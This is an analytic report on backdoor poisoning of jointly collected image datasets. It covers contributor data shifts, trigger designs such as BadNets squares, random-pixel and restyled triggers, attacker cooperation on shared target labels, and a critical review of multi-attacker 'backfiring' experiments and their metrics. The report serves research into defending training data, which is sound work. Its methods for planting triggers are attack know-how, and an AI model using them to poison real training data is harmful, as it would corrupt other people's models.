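# Defending jointly collected training data against differences between contributors

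## How pooled datasets differ inside, and how a defence is measured

Many machine-learning models learn from data that several parties collected. Hospitals pool their scans, volunteers upload photographs, and companies pay strangers to label data. Each party is a contributor, and the data it holds and supplies is its private dataset. The union of all the private datasets is the joint dataset, on which somebody trains one model. Pooling provides more data, but honest contributors differ in ways that can make the model worse, and a dishonest one can hide something in its share that makes the model fail when an attacker triggers it. Defences exist against both problems, but they are hard to design separately because whoever trains the model often cannot tell an unusual contributor from a hostile one.

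Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, treat joint data collection as a single-turn game in which contributors hand over their private datasets and a "defender" then trains a model on all of them. The defender can inspect every item but has no record of which items an attacker altered. In federated learning, a related arrangement, contributors keep their data and send only updates to a shared model, so the defender sees even less.

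### Five contributors and three kinds of shift

Suppose five contributors each send 2,000 labelled photographs for a model that sorts pictures into ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. These are the classes of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs used in many experiments in this field. One contributor's photographs are unremarkable. One contributor lives by a harbour and sends mostly ships. One uses an old camera that leaves a blue cast and coarse grain. One labels pickups "automobile", while everybody else labels them "truck". The last is an attacker, who has pasted a small yellow square into 100 photographs of things other than birds and labelled them all "bird".

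Let x be a photograph and y its label. The old camera changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, which is called covariate shift. Its pictures look different, but a deer is still labelled a deer. The harbour changes P(y), the label frequencies, which is called label shift. The pickup convention changes P(y | x), the relation of input to label, because the same photograph gets a different label depending on who sent it. This is called concept shift. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, illustrate covariate shift with an older patient population, label shift with a different rate of disease, and concept shift with a revised treatment protocol. They add that in healthcare several shifts usually occur together.

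The terminology is not quite settled. Strictly, a new camera changes what a deer looks like, P(x | y). Butler and colleagues put this kind of change in its own category, while *FLUX* (2025), a paper on grouping similar contributors, lists it as a form of concept shift. In this report, it counts as a shift in inputs.

Concept shift is especially hard to handle because more data does not resolve it. If all five contributors send equally many pickups, a fifth of the pickups in the joint dataset carry the label "automobile", whether there are fifty or fifty thousand. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) tests an extreme case in which groups of contributors have the same ten classes but differently shuffled labels. Averaging the groups' models then produces one that suits none of them. Milder versions are common in medicine. The survey *From Euclidean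 to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that use different blood pressure standards to diagnose hypertension. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) investigated why chest X-ray models did poorly on other people's datasets, and the evidence pointed to a shift in the labels rather than the images.

Such differences appear to lower accuracy even when nobody is cheating. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gathers published federated-learning results on two collections of about 800,000 handwritten characters each. The median accuracy was 88.84% on the ordinary collection and 80.94% on the version where each contributor is one writer. The results come from different papers with different models, so the eight-point gap is only a rough guide. The paper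 also warns about a common way of simulating contributors, which splits each class among them in random proportions, say 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% for five contributors. This mainly changes label frequencies. The simulated contributors still share the same camera and the same definition of a truck, so the measured accuracy can be higher than it would be with real contributors.

### How a backdoor works

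The yellow square is a trigger, and the link from the square to "bird" is a backdoor. The attacker pastes the square into a hundred photographs of trucks, cats and other classes, changes their labels to "bird", and submits them with the rest. The defender trains on all 10,000 photographs. In the altered ones, everything except the square points to another class, so the model can fit their labels most easily by learning to associate the square with "bird". Nothing else in the joint dataset contradicts that link. The trained model classifies ordinary photographs as well as one trained without the altered photographs, but it outputs "bird" when the attacker pastes the square onto a truck.

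Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) state in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the attacker needs the trigger to work while performance on untouched inputs hardly changes. They cite work in which only about 100 poisoned examples were enough to attack datasets gathered from the web.

Papers measure the amount of poison as a fraction of either the attacker's private dataset or the joint dataset. The attacker in the example has poisoned 5% of a private dataset but only 1% of the joint dataset. The second figure is the poisoned share. For N attackers who split their part of the data equally, Datta and Shadbolt compute it as (1 − V) × p / N, where V is the fraction of the joint dataset that does not come from attackers and p is the fraction of a private dataset that its owner poisons. In the example, this gives (1 − 0.8) × 0.05 / 1 = 0.01.

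An attack that mislabels its images, like this one, is a dirty-label attack. Anyone who looks at the images will notice a truck labelled "bird". A clean-label attack avoids this by putting the square only on real birds, whose labels are correct. But the model can already recognise a bird by its beak and wings, so training does little to make it rely on the square. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) addressed this by first making the poisoned images hard to classify from their natural features. When they removed the trigger from those images, the model's error on them stayed high throughout training, which indicates that it was relying on the trigger. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, point out that contributors who label their own data don't need to take these steps.

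Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, so the training images contain no trigger. FLIP chooses the label changes so that the model follows the same path during training as it would if trained on triggered images. With 3% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen source class as the attacker's target class.

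### Odd or hostile

In the five-contributor dataset, a filter for unusual-looking pictures will remove the old camera's 2,000 photographs long before it reaches the attacker's hundred. A filter for labels that most people would dispute will remove the false birds, but also the pickups. Either way, the defender loses unusual, honest data that the other contributors cannot replace.

Models pick up differences between sources that people miss, so inspecting the images more closely may not help. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large image collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for twenty human experts. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the network's success to image resolution, which leaves detectable traces even after all the images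 are resized to the same dimensions. When they grouped the images by content instead, the collections became nearly indistinguishable.

Suppose the owner of the old camera lives beside a deer park. Blue cast and coarse grain then correlate with the label "deer" in the joint dataset, and the model may learn to label any grainy, bluish photograph "deer". This behaves like a backdoor, although nobody planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues give real examples. Adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, towards "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. They also built a deliberate backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled cats. It is unclear whether a detector should flag a cat in a hat.

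They argue that the question has no solution without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defence makes some, stated or not. A common assumption is that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the model's internal representation. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison around it, can make that assumption false.

Federated learning has the same problem, but with model updates instead of photographs. Honest updates vary widely when contributors differ, and *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) describes how attackers can keep their updates within that range. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that a rule that trims outliers may therefore drop a useful minority contributor or let in an attacker who resembles one.

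### Three measures

To test a defence, researchers paste the trigger onto photographs that the model has never seen and count the outputs.

Accuracy on poisoned labels, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of these triggered images that get the attacker's label. Despite the word "accuracy", a low value is better for the defender, because it means the attack has failed. Accuracy on true labels under a trigger is the share of the same images that still get their correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that get their correct label. The defender wants both of these last two to be high.

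The counts below are invented for an example with 100 triggered photographs, none of which shows a bird, and 100 untouched photographs, ten from each of the ten classes.

| Model | Triggered: "bird" | Triggered: correct label | Triggered: other wrong label | Untouched: correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor works | 95 | 4 | 1 | 90 |
| Trigger has no effect | 1 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Trigger makes the output random | 10 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
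| Output is always "ship" | 0 | 11 | 89 | 10 |

A model that labels every image "ship" has zero accuracy on poisoned labels, the best possible score for a defence. The model is still useless, as its low clean accuracy shows. A model that gives random outputs only when an image contains the trigger is harder to catch because it classifies ordinary photographs well. Its attacker cannot get "bird" on demand but can still disrupt the classification of any picture by adding a square. Only accuracy on the true labels of triggered images reveals this. Something similar can happen when several attackers poison one dataset with different triggers, which is known as the backfiring effect.

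*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, combines the measures into two scores. The first is half of (1 + the fall in accuracy on poisoned labels − the fall in clean accuracy), with a negative fall counted as zero. Measured against the model with the working backdoor, the model unaffected by the trigger scores 0.97, the one with random outputs 0.925 and the all-ship model 0.575. Doing nothing would score 0.5. This score therefore barely separates a defence that works from random output. The second score replaces the fall in accuracy on poisoned labels with the gain in accuracy on true labels under a trigger, and the same three models score 0.93, 0.53 and 0.135.

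The chance level is the share of triggered images that would get the attacker's label under random guessing. It equals 1 divided by the number of classes, so with ten classes it is 10%. Attack success can fall below this level. In Datta and Shadbolt's ten-class results with five attackers, individual attackers score 3.4%, 1.8% and 0.0%, and Datta and colleagues had earlier recorded 1.3%. Datta and Shadbolt nevertheless call the chance level a "lower bound" on attack success, arguing that outputs on triggered images become uniformly random as the number of attackers grows without limit.

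A model that ignores the trigger and has accuracy a on K classes gets 1 − a of the images wrong. If the errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels, the attacker's label receives (1 − a)/(K − 1) of the images, or about 1.1% for a = 0.9 and K = 10. This share reaches 1/K only when a falls to 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing.

In practice, error rates vary between classes. Dey and Islam trained models on entirely clean labels and then applied the trigger. The models classified 0.1% of trucks as "deer", but 6.1% of dogs as "cat". A defence that reduces the attack's success rate on dogs to 6% has therefore removed the backdoor's whole effect, while a 6% success rate on trucks would mean that part of the backdoor had survived.

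The score also depends on whether the test includes items whose true label is already the attacker's. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text, excludes them. Suppose they are included, and ten of the 100 triggered photographs really are birds. A model that ignores the trigger will label about nine of those "bird", plus one of the other ninety, and so score 10%, the same as random guessing. Datta and Shadbolt seem to include such items. For a lone attacker on handwritten digits, they report 100.0% on poisoned labels and 10.4% on true labels. If both figures come from the same images, they can add up to more than 100% only if the two labels match on some images. In such an experiment, a score near 10% could come from a model that no longer responds to the trigger or from one that is guessing at random, so accuracy on true labels is needed to tell them apart.

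### Making the data alike, or making the model care less

Defenders can respond to differences between contributors in two broad ways. Harmonisation transforms the private datasets so that they look alike before training. Butler and colleagues imagine two hospitals whose monitors record the same patient differently; calibrating the measurements fixes their sepsis model, but reweighting the data does not. Augmentation leaves the differences in place and trains the model on altered or mixed copies of the data (cropped, recoloured, or combined in pairs, as in CutMix and mixup), so that it relies less on incidental features. In the photograph example, harmonisation would correct the blue cast and could bring the pickups under one convention, but it would probably leave the yellow square in place. Augmentation would sometimes crop the square out or blend it with a photograph of something else,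 which weakens its link to "bird", but it would do nothing for the pickups. Datta and Shadbolt advise defenders to make the joint dataset robust to inconsistencies between contributors, and they expect augmentation to "lower the accuracy w.r.t. poisoned labels", which would help the defender. They also report that some defences designed for a single attacker made attacks more successful when there were several attackers.

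## Several attackers poisoning one image dataset

The attacker with the yellow square acted alone, but a dataset that takes photographs from strangers could attract several attackers, each with a different trigger. In 2021 Datta and colleagues found that the more attackers they added, the less often each attacker's trigger worked, contrary to what one would expect. They called this backfiring. A year later Datta and Shadbolt extended the experiments to more datasets and models in a workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They concluded that existing models may not need much defence where several attackers are likely, and that defenders could turn to other kinds of robustness.

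That advice would save defenders a lot of work, but the experiments may not support it. Attackers did spoil one another's backdoors, though much of the effect seems to come from the unusual triggers that the researchers used.

### The game

In this single-turn game, the attackers cannot see one another's data. Each attacker chooses a trigger, a target label and the fraction p of its private dataset to poison, then gives the defender 80% of the dataset and keeps 20% for testing. After the defender trains the model, each attacker adds its trigger to the photographs it kept. The attacker's payoff is its success rate on those photographs, and the defender's payoff is 1 minus the attackers' average payoff.

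Averaging across attackers is questionable. If one attacker in ten has a backdoor that always works and the other nine have none, the defender's payoff is 90%, even though that attacker can still control the model's output at will.

BadNets, the standard attack of this kind, puts the same small square in the corner of every poisoned picture. A hundred attackers using it would all have the same trigger, so the researchers scattered random pixels over the picture instead. In the 2022 version, an attacker goes through the pixel positions, picks each one with probability ε (the trigger density) and fills it with a random colour. Let z be the mask of picked positions (1 where picked, 0 elsewhere), m the colours, and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel. A photograph x then becomes

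x ⊙ (1 − z) + m ⊙ z.

The attacker draws z and m once and reuses them on every poisoned photograph. Most of the 2022 experiments set ε to 0.55, which replaces about 563 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 photograph with coloured noise. This is much easier to see than a small yellow square.

In the 2021 version, the single number p set the fraction of the private dataset that the attacker poisons, the extent of the region that holds the trigger, and the fraction of that region that the trigger fills. If the extent applies to both height and width, the trigger changes about 8 pixels at p = 0.2 and about 750 at p = 0.9. Raising p therefore both adds poisoned photographs and enlarges the trigger, which makes some of the results hard to interpret.

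### From one attacker to a hundred

Datta and colleagues gave the defender 40% of the joint dataset and divided the other 60% equally among the attackers, who all used p = 0.2. The model was ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, and the values in its second column come from the earlier formula, (1 − V) × p / N, with V = 0.4.

| Attackers | Poisoned share of each | Mean attack success | Clean accuracy |
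|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 6% | 45.4% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 22.3% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 12.7% | 79.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 9.3% | 74.5% |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, mean attack success fell from 96.3% to 5.1%. Success appears to be roughly divided by the number of attackers, although Datta and colleagues describe the fall as linear. Two attackers get about half of the lone attacker's success and five get a little more than a fifth, after which the figures level off near 10%. This protection came with an 18-point drop in clean accuracy. The reason is unclear, since the attackers together poison 12% of the joint dataset in every row.

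Each new attacker also shrinks the others' share of the poisoned data. With a hundred attackers, each has a hundredth of the poison a lone attacker would have, so the fall in attack success might be due to dilution, with too few examples to teach the model any one trigger. It might instead be due to conflict, where attackers fail even with plenty of examples because one model cannot meet all their goals. The difference matters to a defender because an attacker can overcome dilution by contributing more data, perhaps under several names, but that may not help against conflict.

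When five attackers all targeted "bird" and one raised p from 0.2 to 0.4, its score rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, while the other four ended between 1.3% and 9.2%. When all five raised p to 0.9, each scored between 6.7% and 8.3%. Each attacker's poisoned share was then 0.6 × 0.9 / 5, or 10.8%, nearly as much as an attacker acting alone had, so dilution can hardly explain the collapse. Datta and colleagues compare this outcome to mutually assured destruction.

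The result is still strange, because at p = 0.9 noisy photographs labelled "bird" make up 54% of the joint dataset. A model that had learned only how common each label is would call most noisy photographs birds, but this model did so less than a tenth of the time.

Other figures in the same paper are also inconsistent. Four attackers aiming at "bird" with p = 0.2 score between 11.6% and 14.1% in one table and between 45.0% and 53.3% in another. The second table is from an experiment on target labels, where the four attackers' mean fell from 48.5% to 19.7% when each switched to a different label. The random triggers probably differed between the two runs. If so, the random choice of triggers can matter about as much as the number of attackers, and small differences in these tables mean little.

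### Where a share of 0.005 comes from

In the 2022 paper's experiments on cooperation, Datta and Shadbolt give the defender a tenth of the joint dataset and have five attackers poison 55% of their private datasets. The formula gives each attacker a poisoned share of 0.9 × 0.55 / 5 = 0.099, but the table lists 0.005.

The appendix has the answer. To stop the share from shrinking as attackers join, Datta and Shadbolt fixed it at the value it would have with the largest number of attackers in the experiment. Here that number is 100, and 0.9 × 0.55 / 100 is 0.00495. Each attacker therefore poisons about 300 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs, whether there are five attackers or a hundred. (The appendix's list of default settings gives the defender half of the data in this experiment rather than a tenth, but it also arrives at 0.005 by dividing by 100.)

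The 2022 design should be able to separate conflict from dilution, which the 2021 design could not. In the appendix's comparison of four datasets, each attacker's share is 0.0044, or 264 photographs in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL10 contains photographs of objects much like those in CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack success, 1 attacker | Mean attack success, 100 attackers | Validation accuracy, 1 attacker | Validation accuracy, 100 attackers |
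|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 27.5% ± 22.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 98.1% | 12.3% ± 19.1 | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% ± 14.0 | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| STL10 | 100.0% | 12.6% ± 15.4 | 95.4% | 71.9% |

At face value, this is good evidence of conflict. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 264 photographs succeeds 89.8% of the time alone and 12.1% of the time with 99 rivals. The standard deviations across attackers (the figures after the ± signs) are larger than the means on three of the four datasets, so a few attackers must be doing much better than the rest.

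But the validation figures do not fit the stated shares. The defender sets aside a fifth of the joint dataset for validation, and Datta and Shadbolt say that the correct answer for poisoned images there is the attacker's label. If a hundred attackers each poison 0.44% of the joint dataset, 44% of the validation set should be poisoned. For MNIST, the table lists a validation accuracy of 99.7%, but the model gives the attacker's label to only 27.5% of triggered images. Even if it classified every other image correctly, its validation accuracy could not exceed 56% + 0.44 × 27.5%, or about 68%.

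The published figures do not show whether the validation set contained hardly any poisoned pictures, contrary to the description, or the attackers poisoned much less than the appendix claims. An accuracy of 99.7% would allow about 0.4% of the validation set to be poisoned, which is close to the share that the appendix assigns to a single attacker. If 0.44% was really the total for all hundred attackers, each poisoned only two or three photographs, and dilution could explain everything.

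Model size made little difference. Datta and Shadbolt trained networks with 15,722 to almost 129 million parameters, and with five attackers the mean attack success fell below 40% across them. They had expected larger models to hold more backdoors, and their Theorem 2 relies on that idea. In the theorem, a model of fixed size can hold only a limited number of backdoors, and training keeps the ones that reduce the total error. But if limited capacity were the cause of the low success, a network with 8,000 times as many parameters should have learned the five triggers better.

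### Whether the model guesses at random

Theorem 1 gives a different explanation. It is the basis for the claim that outputs on triggered photographs become uniformly random as the number of attackers grows, which would bring every attacker's success rate to chance.

The argument treats a triggered photograph as a clean photograph x plus a trigger t, and splits the training loss in the same way. Datta and Shadbolt use a linear model, f(x) = θx, whose loss is f(x) − y. Adding t to the photograph and changing the label from y to y′ changes the loss by θt − (y′ − y). The slope of this change with respect to θ is t, so the trigger's contribution to each training step is the trigger itself. With infinitely many attackers, they say, the triggers form a random distribution. The training steps due to triggers are then random too, and so is the model's response to any trigger.

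Several of these steps are weak. The lemma behind the argument shows only that a random photograph plus a trigger is still a random variable, which need not be uniform, just as a loaded die is random but favors some numbers. Triggers may vary randomly across attackers, but each attacker draws one trigger and repeats it hundreds of times with the same label, which gives the model a regular pattern to learn.

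Even in a linear model, the attackers' triggers need not conflict. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (1,024 pixels in three colours), so a linear function can respond separately to up to 3,072 triggers, provided that none is a linear combination of the others. Considering the triggers alone, the model could easily accommodate a hundred attackers. The theorem might still hold for infinitely many attackers and a finite model, but that would not show that five or a hundred attackers must conflict.

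The theorem also implies that if outputs on triggered photographs are uniformly random, a tenth of them should match the true labels by chance, however faint the trigger. Datta and Shadbolt (2022) measured both kinds of accuracy at several trigger densities in *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks*, a follow-up to the first paper. These are their results for p = 0.4.

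| Trigger density | Attack success with 1 / 10 / 100 attackers | Accuracy on true labels with 1 / 10 / 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.3% / 14.8% / 9.2% | 30.5% / 39.3% / 36.6% |
| 0.4 | 78.7% / 17.9% / 11.0% | 13.0% / 14.6% / 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 93.6% / 17.2% / 13.8% | 10.1% / 12.4% / 12.1% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% / 30.0% / 9.0% | 10.0% / 9.8% / 10.1% |

At a density of 0.1, a hundred attackers average 9.2%, close to the theorem's figure, but the model still labels 36.6% of the triggered photographs correctly, more than random guessing would. Accuracy on true labels falls to about 10% at high densities, which the follow-up paper treats as a side effect of backfiring. The table suggests a simpler cause, that the noise hides the photograph. Accuracy on true labels hardly changes with the number of attackers, but it falls steeply as the noise covers more of the photograph, which is completely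 covered at a density of 1.0.

A success rate near 10% doesn't prove that the model is guessing either. The appendix to the first paper confirms that about a tenth of the test photographs come from the attacker's target class. Datta and Shadbolt suggest subtracting 10 percentage points for a fairer figure, but they don't do this in their tables.

In the bottom row of the table, mean success with ten attackers is 30.0% and the standard deviation is 48.3 points, which is exactly what three complete successes and seven complete failures would give. At the other poison rates, the ten-attacker figure is 10% ± 31.6, or one success and nine failures. Each attack succeeds or fails completely because, when the trigger covers the whole image, all of one attacker's poisoned photographs become the same picture of coloured noise, and the model gives that picture the same label every time.

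The model would only need to memorise ten pictures for all ten attacks to succeed. It memorised between one and three, probably because it can hardly distinguish one image of coloured noise from another.

### A hundred attackers with one target

If the network confuses the triggers with one another, attackers with different targets have the same problem as the contributors who disagreed on what to call a pickup. The network is trained on many different labels for what it treats as one kind of picture. The attackers should then be able to solve their problem by agreeing on a label.

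Datta and Shadbolt tested 100 attackers with random triggers of density 0.55, varying only the target labels. Mean success was 20.4% when the attackers were spread evenly over five labels and 99.8% when they all targeted "deer". The design gave each attacker the same share of the data in both cases, so dilution alone cannot explain the gap.

Suppose the model treats all the triggers as the same noise and picks each label in proportion to the number of attackers who chose it. With five equally popular labels, every attacker succeeds 20% of the time. If 40 attackers choose "deer" and 20 choose each of three other labels, the "deer" group succeeds 40% of the time and the others 20%, for a mean of 28% across all attackers. Theorem 1 predicts 10% in every case.

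| Targets of the 100 attackers | Observed mean | If the model treats all triggers as one | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on each of five labels | 20.4% | 20% | 10% |
| 40 on "deer", 20 on each of three others | 30.8% | 28% | 10% |
| All on "deer" | 99.8% | 100% | 10% |

Random triggers also overlap more as their density increases. If two attackers each pick pixel positions at random with probability ε, about a fraction ε of each attacker's positions will also be picked by the other. The cosine distance between their masks, which is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no overlap, is therefore about 1 − ε. At a density of 0.55 that is 0.45, and Datta and Shadbolt measured 0.453. At 0.95 the measured distances are around 0.05, so the masks are almost identical.

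In runs with five attackers sharing a label, mean success rises from 38.2% to 93.7% to 98.4% as trigger density increases from 0.15 to 0.55 to 0.95 and the triggers become more alike. This is weaker support than it looks, since denser triggers also work better for a lone attacker. When the five attackers use different labels at a density of 0.55, the single-noise account wrongly predicts 20% success. The observed mean is 6.6%, so the model must have been giving most of those photographs labels other than the attackers' targets.

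Datta and Shadbolt doubt that similarity is the full explanation, because shared labels help at every distance they tried. Elsewhere, though, they suggest that the attackers' triggers overlap in a region that the model learns to recognise, which makes the group resemble a single attacker. They could easily test this directly by drawing a random trigger that no attacker used, adding it to clean photographs and checking whether the model classifies them as deer, but they do not report doing so.

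To make the triggers as different as possible, each attacker transformed a common random pattern with a separate random orthogonal matrix, which brought the cosine distances between triggers close to 1. A hundred such attackers targeting five labels averaged 10.0%, and they reached only 23.8% when all of them targeted "deer". These results might suggest that shared labels work only when the triggers are alike.

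However, the orthogonal triggers are probably much fainter than the random ones. In the published formula, the matrix entries control how strongly the trigger mixes into each pixel, and the entries of a random 32-by-32 orthogonal matrix are typically about 0.18 in size. The accuracy on true labels also suggests fainter triggers, since the model still recognises about 59% of photographs with an orthogonal trigger, compared with about 10% of those with a random one. Datta and Shadbolt give no results for a lone attacker with an orthogonal trigger. Without that baseline, the 23.8% result could be because distinct triggers cannot reinforce one another or because these triggers are hard to learn.

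The shared-label result is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, where five attackers who all targeted "bird" scored between 3.3% and 18.3%. Datta and colleagues took that as evidence that attackers with the same target weaken one another. The triggers were tiny at p = 0.2, which might explain why the attackers gained nothing from sharing a label. But small triggers do not explain the 7% or 8% at p = 0.9, when the triggers were large and the labels still matched.

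Partial cooperation helped attackers little. When two of five attackers in the 2022 runs shared the target "deer" at a density of 0.55, they scored 16.4% and 8.3%, while a rival aiming at "bird" scored 62.2%. When more attackers poisoned more of their data, success was distributed differently among them, but the average stayed about the same.

Full cooperation also has a weakness. If the defender adds some triggers of its own to the training data, the success rate of five attackers with a shared label drops from 93.7% to 27.4%. The same defence raises the rate for five attackers with different labels from 6.6% to 15.4%. Datta and Shadbolt combine such figures into a table of payoffs and find an equilibrium in which the attackers use random triggers, the defender uses a defence, and mean attack success is 20.3%. That is about twice the chance level, although the paper's abstract places the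 equilibrium "at the lower bound".

### When every attacker's photographs have a different style

Real contributors' images differ in more than their triggers, for example when one contributor uses an old camera, so Datta and Shadbolt also changed the look of the private datasets. They gave each attacker a different painting and used adaptive instance normalisation to apply its colours and textures to the attacker's whole private dataset before adding the trigger.

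Restyling did not affect attack success with one attacker, but with a hundred it lowered success further than backfiring alone had. Datta and Shadbolt had expected the opposite, because a distinctive style could act as an extra part of the trigger. They explain the drop with Theorem 1, but that explanation has the same problems as the theorem. A more modest explanation is that restyling adds another set of differences for the model to learn from only about 30 poisoned photographs per attacker. The model still labeled untriggered photographs well.

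They advise attackers to make their data resemble everybody else's, which follows directly from the result. Their advice to defenders, to "robustify the joint dataset against shift-inconsistencies", is harder to understand, because the differences in style were hurting the attackers. A defender who harmonised the private datasets would remove those differences and might restore some of the attackers' success.

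Augmentation fits better because it adds variety instead of removing it, but Datta and Shadbolt only expected it to help here. Their appendix reports tests of four defences: CutMix, training on triggers that the defender plants, and two filters that remove suspicious items. They ran these against ordinary random-pixel triggers and a clean-label attack, with the defender supplying 80% of the joint dataset. They did not test the defences on restyled private datasets. The advice came from a separate experiment, and the paper does not combine the two. There is better evidence on how well CutMix works on ordinary photographs.

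The same experiments showed a gap in the protection. Attackers who only want the model to give a wrong label, no matter which, can skip the backdoor. They can instead use a model trained on their own data to calculate a small change to a photograph, and make that change at test time. This attack remained effective with a hundred attackers and with restyled data.

### Triggers that do not look alike

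If backfiring depends on triggers that the model confuses, attackers with visibly different triggers should be able to poison the same dataset. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) puts seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once. Their triggers are a checkerboard patch in a corner, a single changed pixel, faint stripes, blended random noise, a blended dimple pattern, altered image frequencies, and a trigger optimised by an algorithm. Each attack has a different target label, and no image carries more than one trigger.

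A single model learned all seven attacks reasonably well, and clean accuracy fell only slightly. The test excluded photographs already in the target class, so they could not have inflated the scores. Together the attacks poisoned about 8% of the data, an average of a little over 1% each. Each of the ten attackers in the 2021 experiment had roughly the same share, but their mean success was 12.7%. A share of that size is evidently enough for a distinctive trigger, even with six other attacks in the dataset. One of the seven triggers is itself random noise, but it was the only one of that kind in this dataset.

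Some attacks worked better alongside others. On a collection of German traffic signs, the single-pixel attack scored 1.0% alone and over 90% alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that the checkerboard patch, which sits in the same corner, caused the increase. Although the patch has a different target label, it may train the network to respond to features in that corner, including the pixel.

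## Ten kinds of trigger in one dataset

The seven attacks that Alex and colleagues combined all worked in one model, which suggests that attackers interfere with one another mainly when their triggers look alike. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, with more than 200 experiments that put up to ten kinds of trigger into one dataset and varied the amount of poison, the target labels and the model.

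### The triggers and the labels

Three of the triggers are small. OnePixel alters a single pixel, BadNets adds a checkerboard patch, and Trojan adds a patch that an algorithm has optimised. Blend (noise), SIG (stripes), Smooth (a soft low-frequency pattern) and Nash (a photo filter) cover the whole photograph. Adv is an adversarially altered version of the BadNets checkerboard. Dynamic and WaNet change each photograph differently, and WaNet does this by bending it slightly.

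Li and colleagues poisoned 10%, 1%, 0.5% or 0.2% of the dataset and divided the poisoned photographs equally among the ten triggers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so each trigger had 500 at the highest rate and ten at the lowest. The models were two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and two sizes of vision transformer. A second dataset had 26,000 pictures from 20 ImageNet classes.

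The attacks used three labelling schemes. In the first, every attacker targets the same label. In the second, each poisoned photograph gets the label after its true one in the list of classes, so a deer is labelled as a dog. In the third, the target labels are random. Each trigger must have kept a single random label, although the published formula seems to assign one to each photograph separately. If it had, no trigger could have reached the 99.7% success rate that several did.

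The attackers' target labels conflict only when they are chosen at random. Under the next-class scheme, all ten triggers have "dog" as the target for a deer. Even random labels overlap somewhat, because when ten triggers each get a random target from ten classes, a few will almost always share one.

### Coexistence, with one exception

These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 when all ten triggers are in the dataset from the start, averaged over the four architectures.

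| Trigger | One label, 10% poison | One label, 0.2% | Random labels, 10% | Random labels, 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 94.0% | 10.6% | 88.7% | 12.4% |
| BadNets | 100.0% | 42.8% | 51.6% | 32.3% |
| Trojan | 99.7% | 33.9% | 99.7% | 12.4% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 52.4% | 99.7% | 48.4% |
| SIG | 99.6% | 50.0% | 99.5% | 54.6% |
| Adv | 99.8% | 38.4% | 41.8% | 13.5% |
| Smooth | 95.9% | 1.8% | 90.1% | 1.4% |
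| Nash | 98.1% | 2.4% | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Dynamic | 100.0% | 90.3% | 99.7% | 53.9% |
| WaNet | 98.0% | 5.4% | 96.8% | 3.5% |
| Mean | 98.5% | 33.3% | 86.4% | 23.3% |

At 10%, most of the backdoors coexist. For example, Trojan and Blend each succeed 99.7% of the time under random labels in models that also contain eight other triggers. Mean clean accuracy stays above 95%.

At the 0.2% rate, some triggers work far better than others. Ten photographs are enough for Dynamic to succeed 90.3% of the time when all attackers share a label, while Smooth and Nash barely work. The next-class scheme averages 88.0% success at the high rate but 3.0% at 0.2%. That scheme would be hard even for a lone attacker, since ten photographs have to teach the model a different answer for each class.

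Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on one trigger at a time. The single triggers averaged 97.96%, and the ten together averaged 97.95%. This is good evidence that combining the triggers did not weaken them, but the combined figure comes from the one-label scheme, where attackers have the least reason to conflict. There are no single-trigger results at the lower rates, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 33.3% comes from competition between triggers and how much from having only ten photographs.

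Random labels do produce one clear conflict, between BadNets, which drops to 51.6%, and Adv, which drops to 41.8%. The other eight triggers average 96.3%, less than two points below their one-label mean. Li and colleagues suggest that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns, but Trojan is also a fixed pattern and its rate didn't drop. More likely, the model can hardly distinguish Adv from BadNets, so each attacker succeeds about half the time, which fits with the two rates adding up to 93%. This looks like the backfiring effect confined to one pair of triggers.

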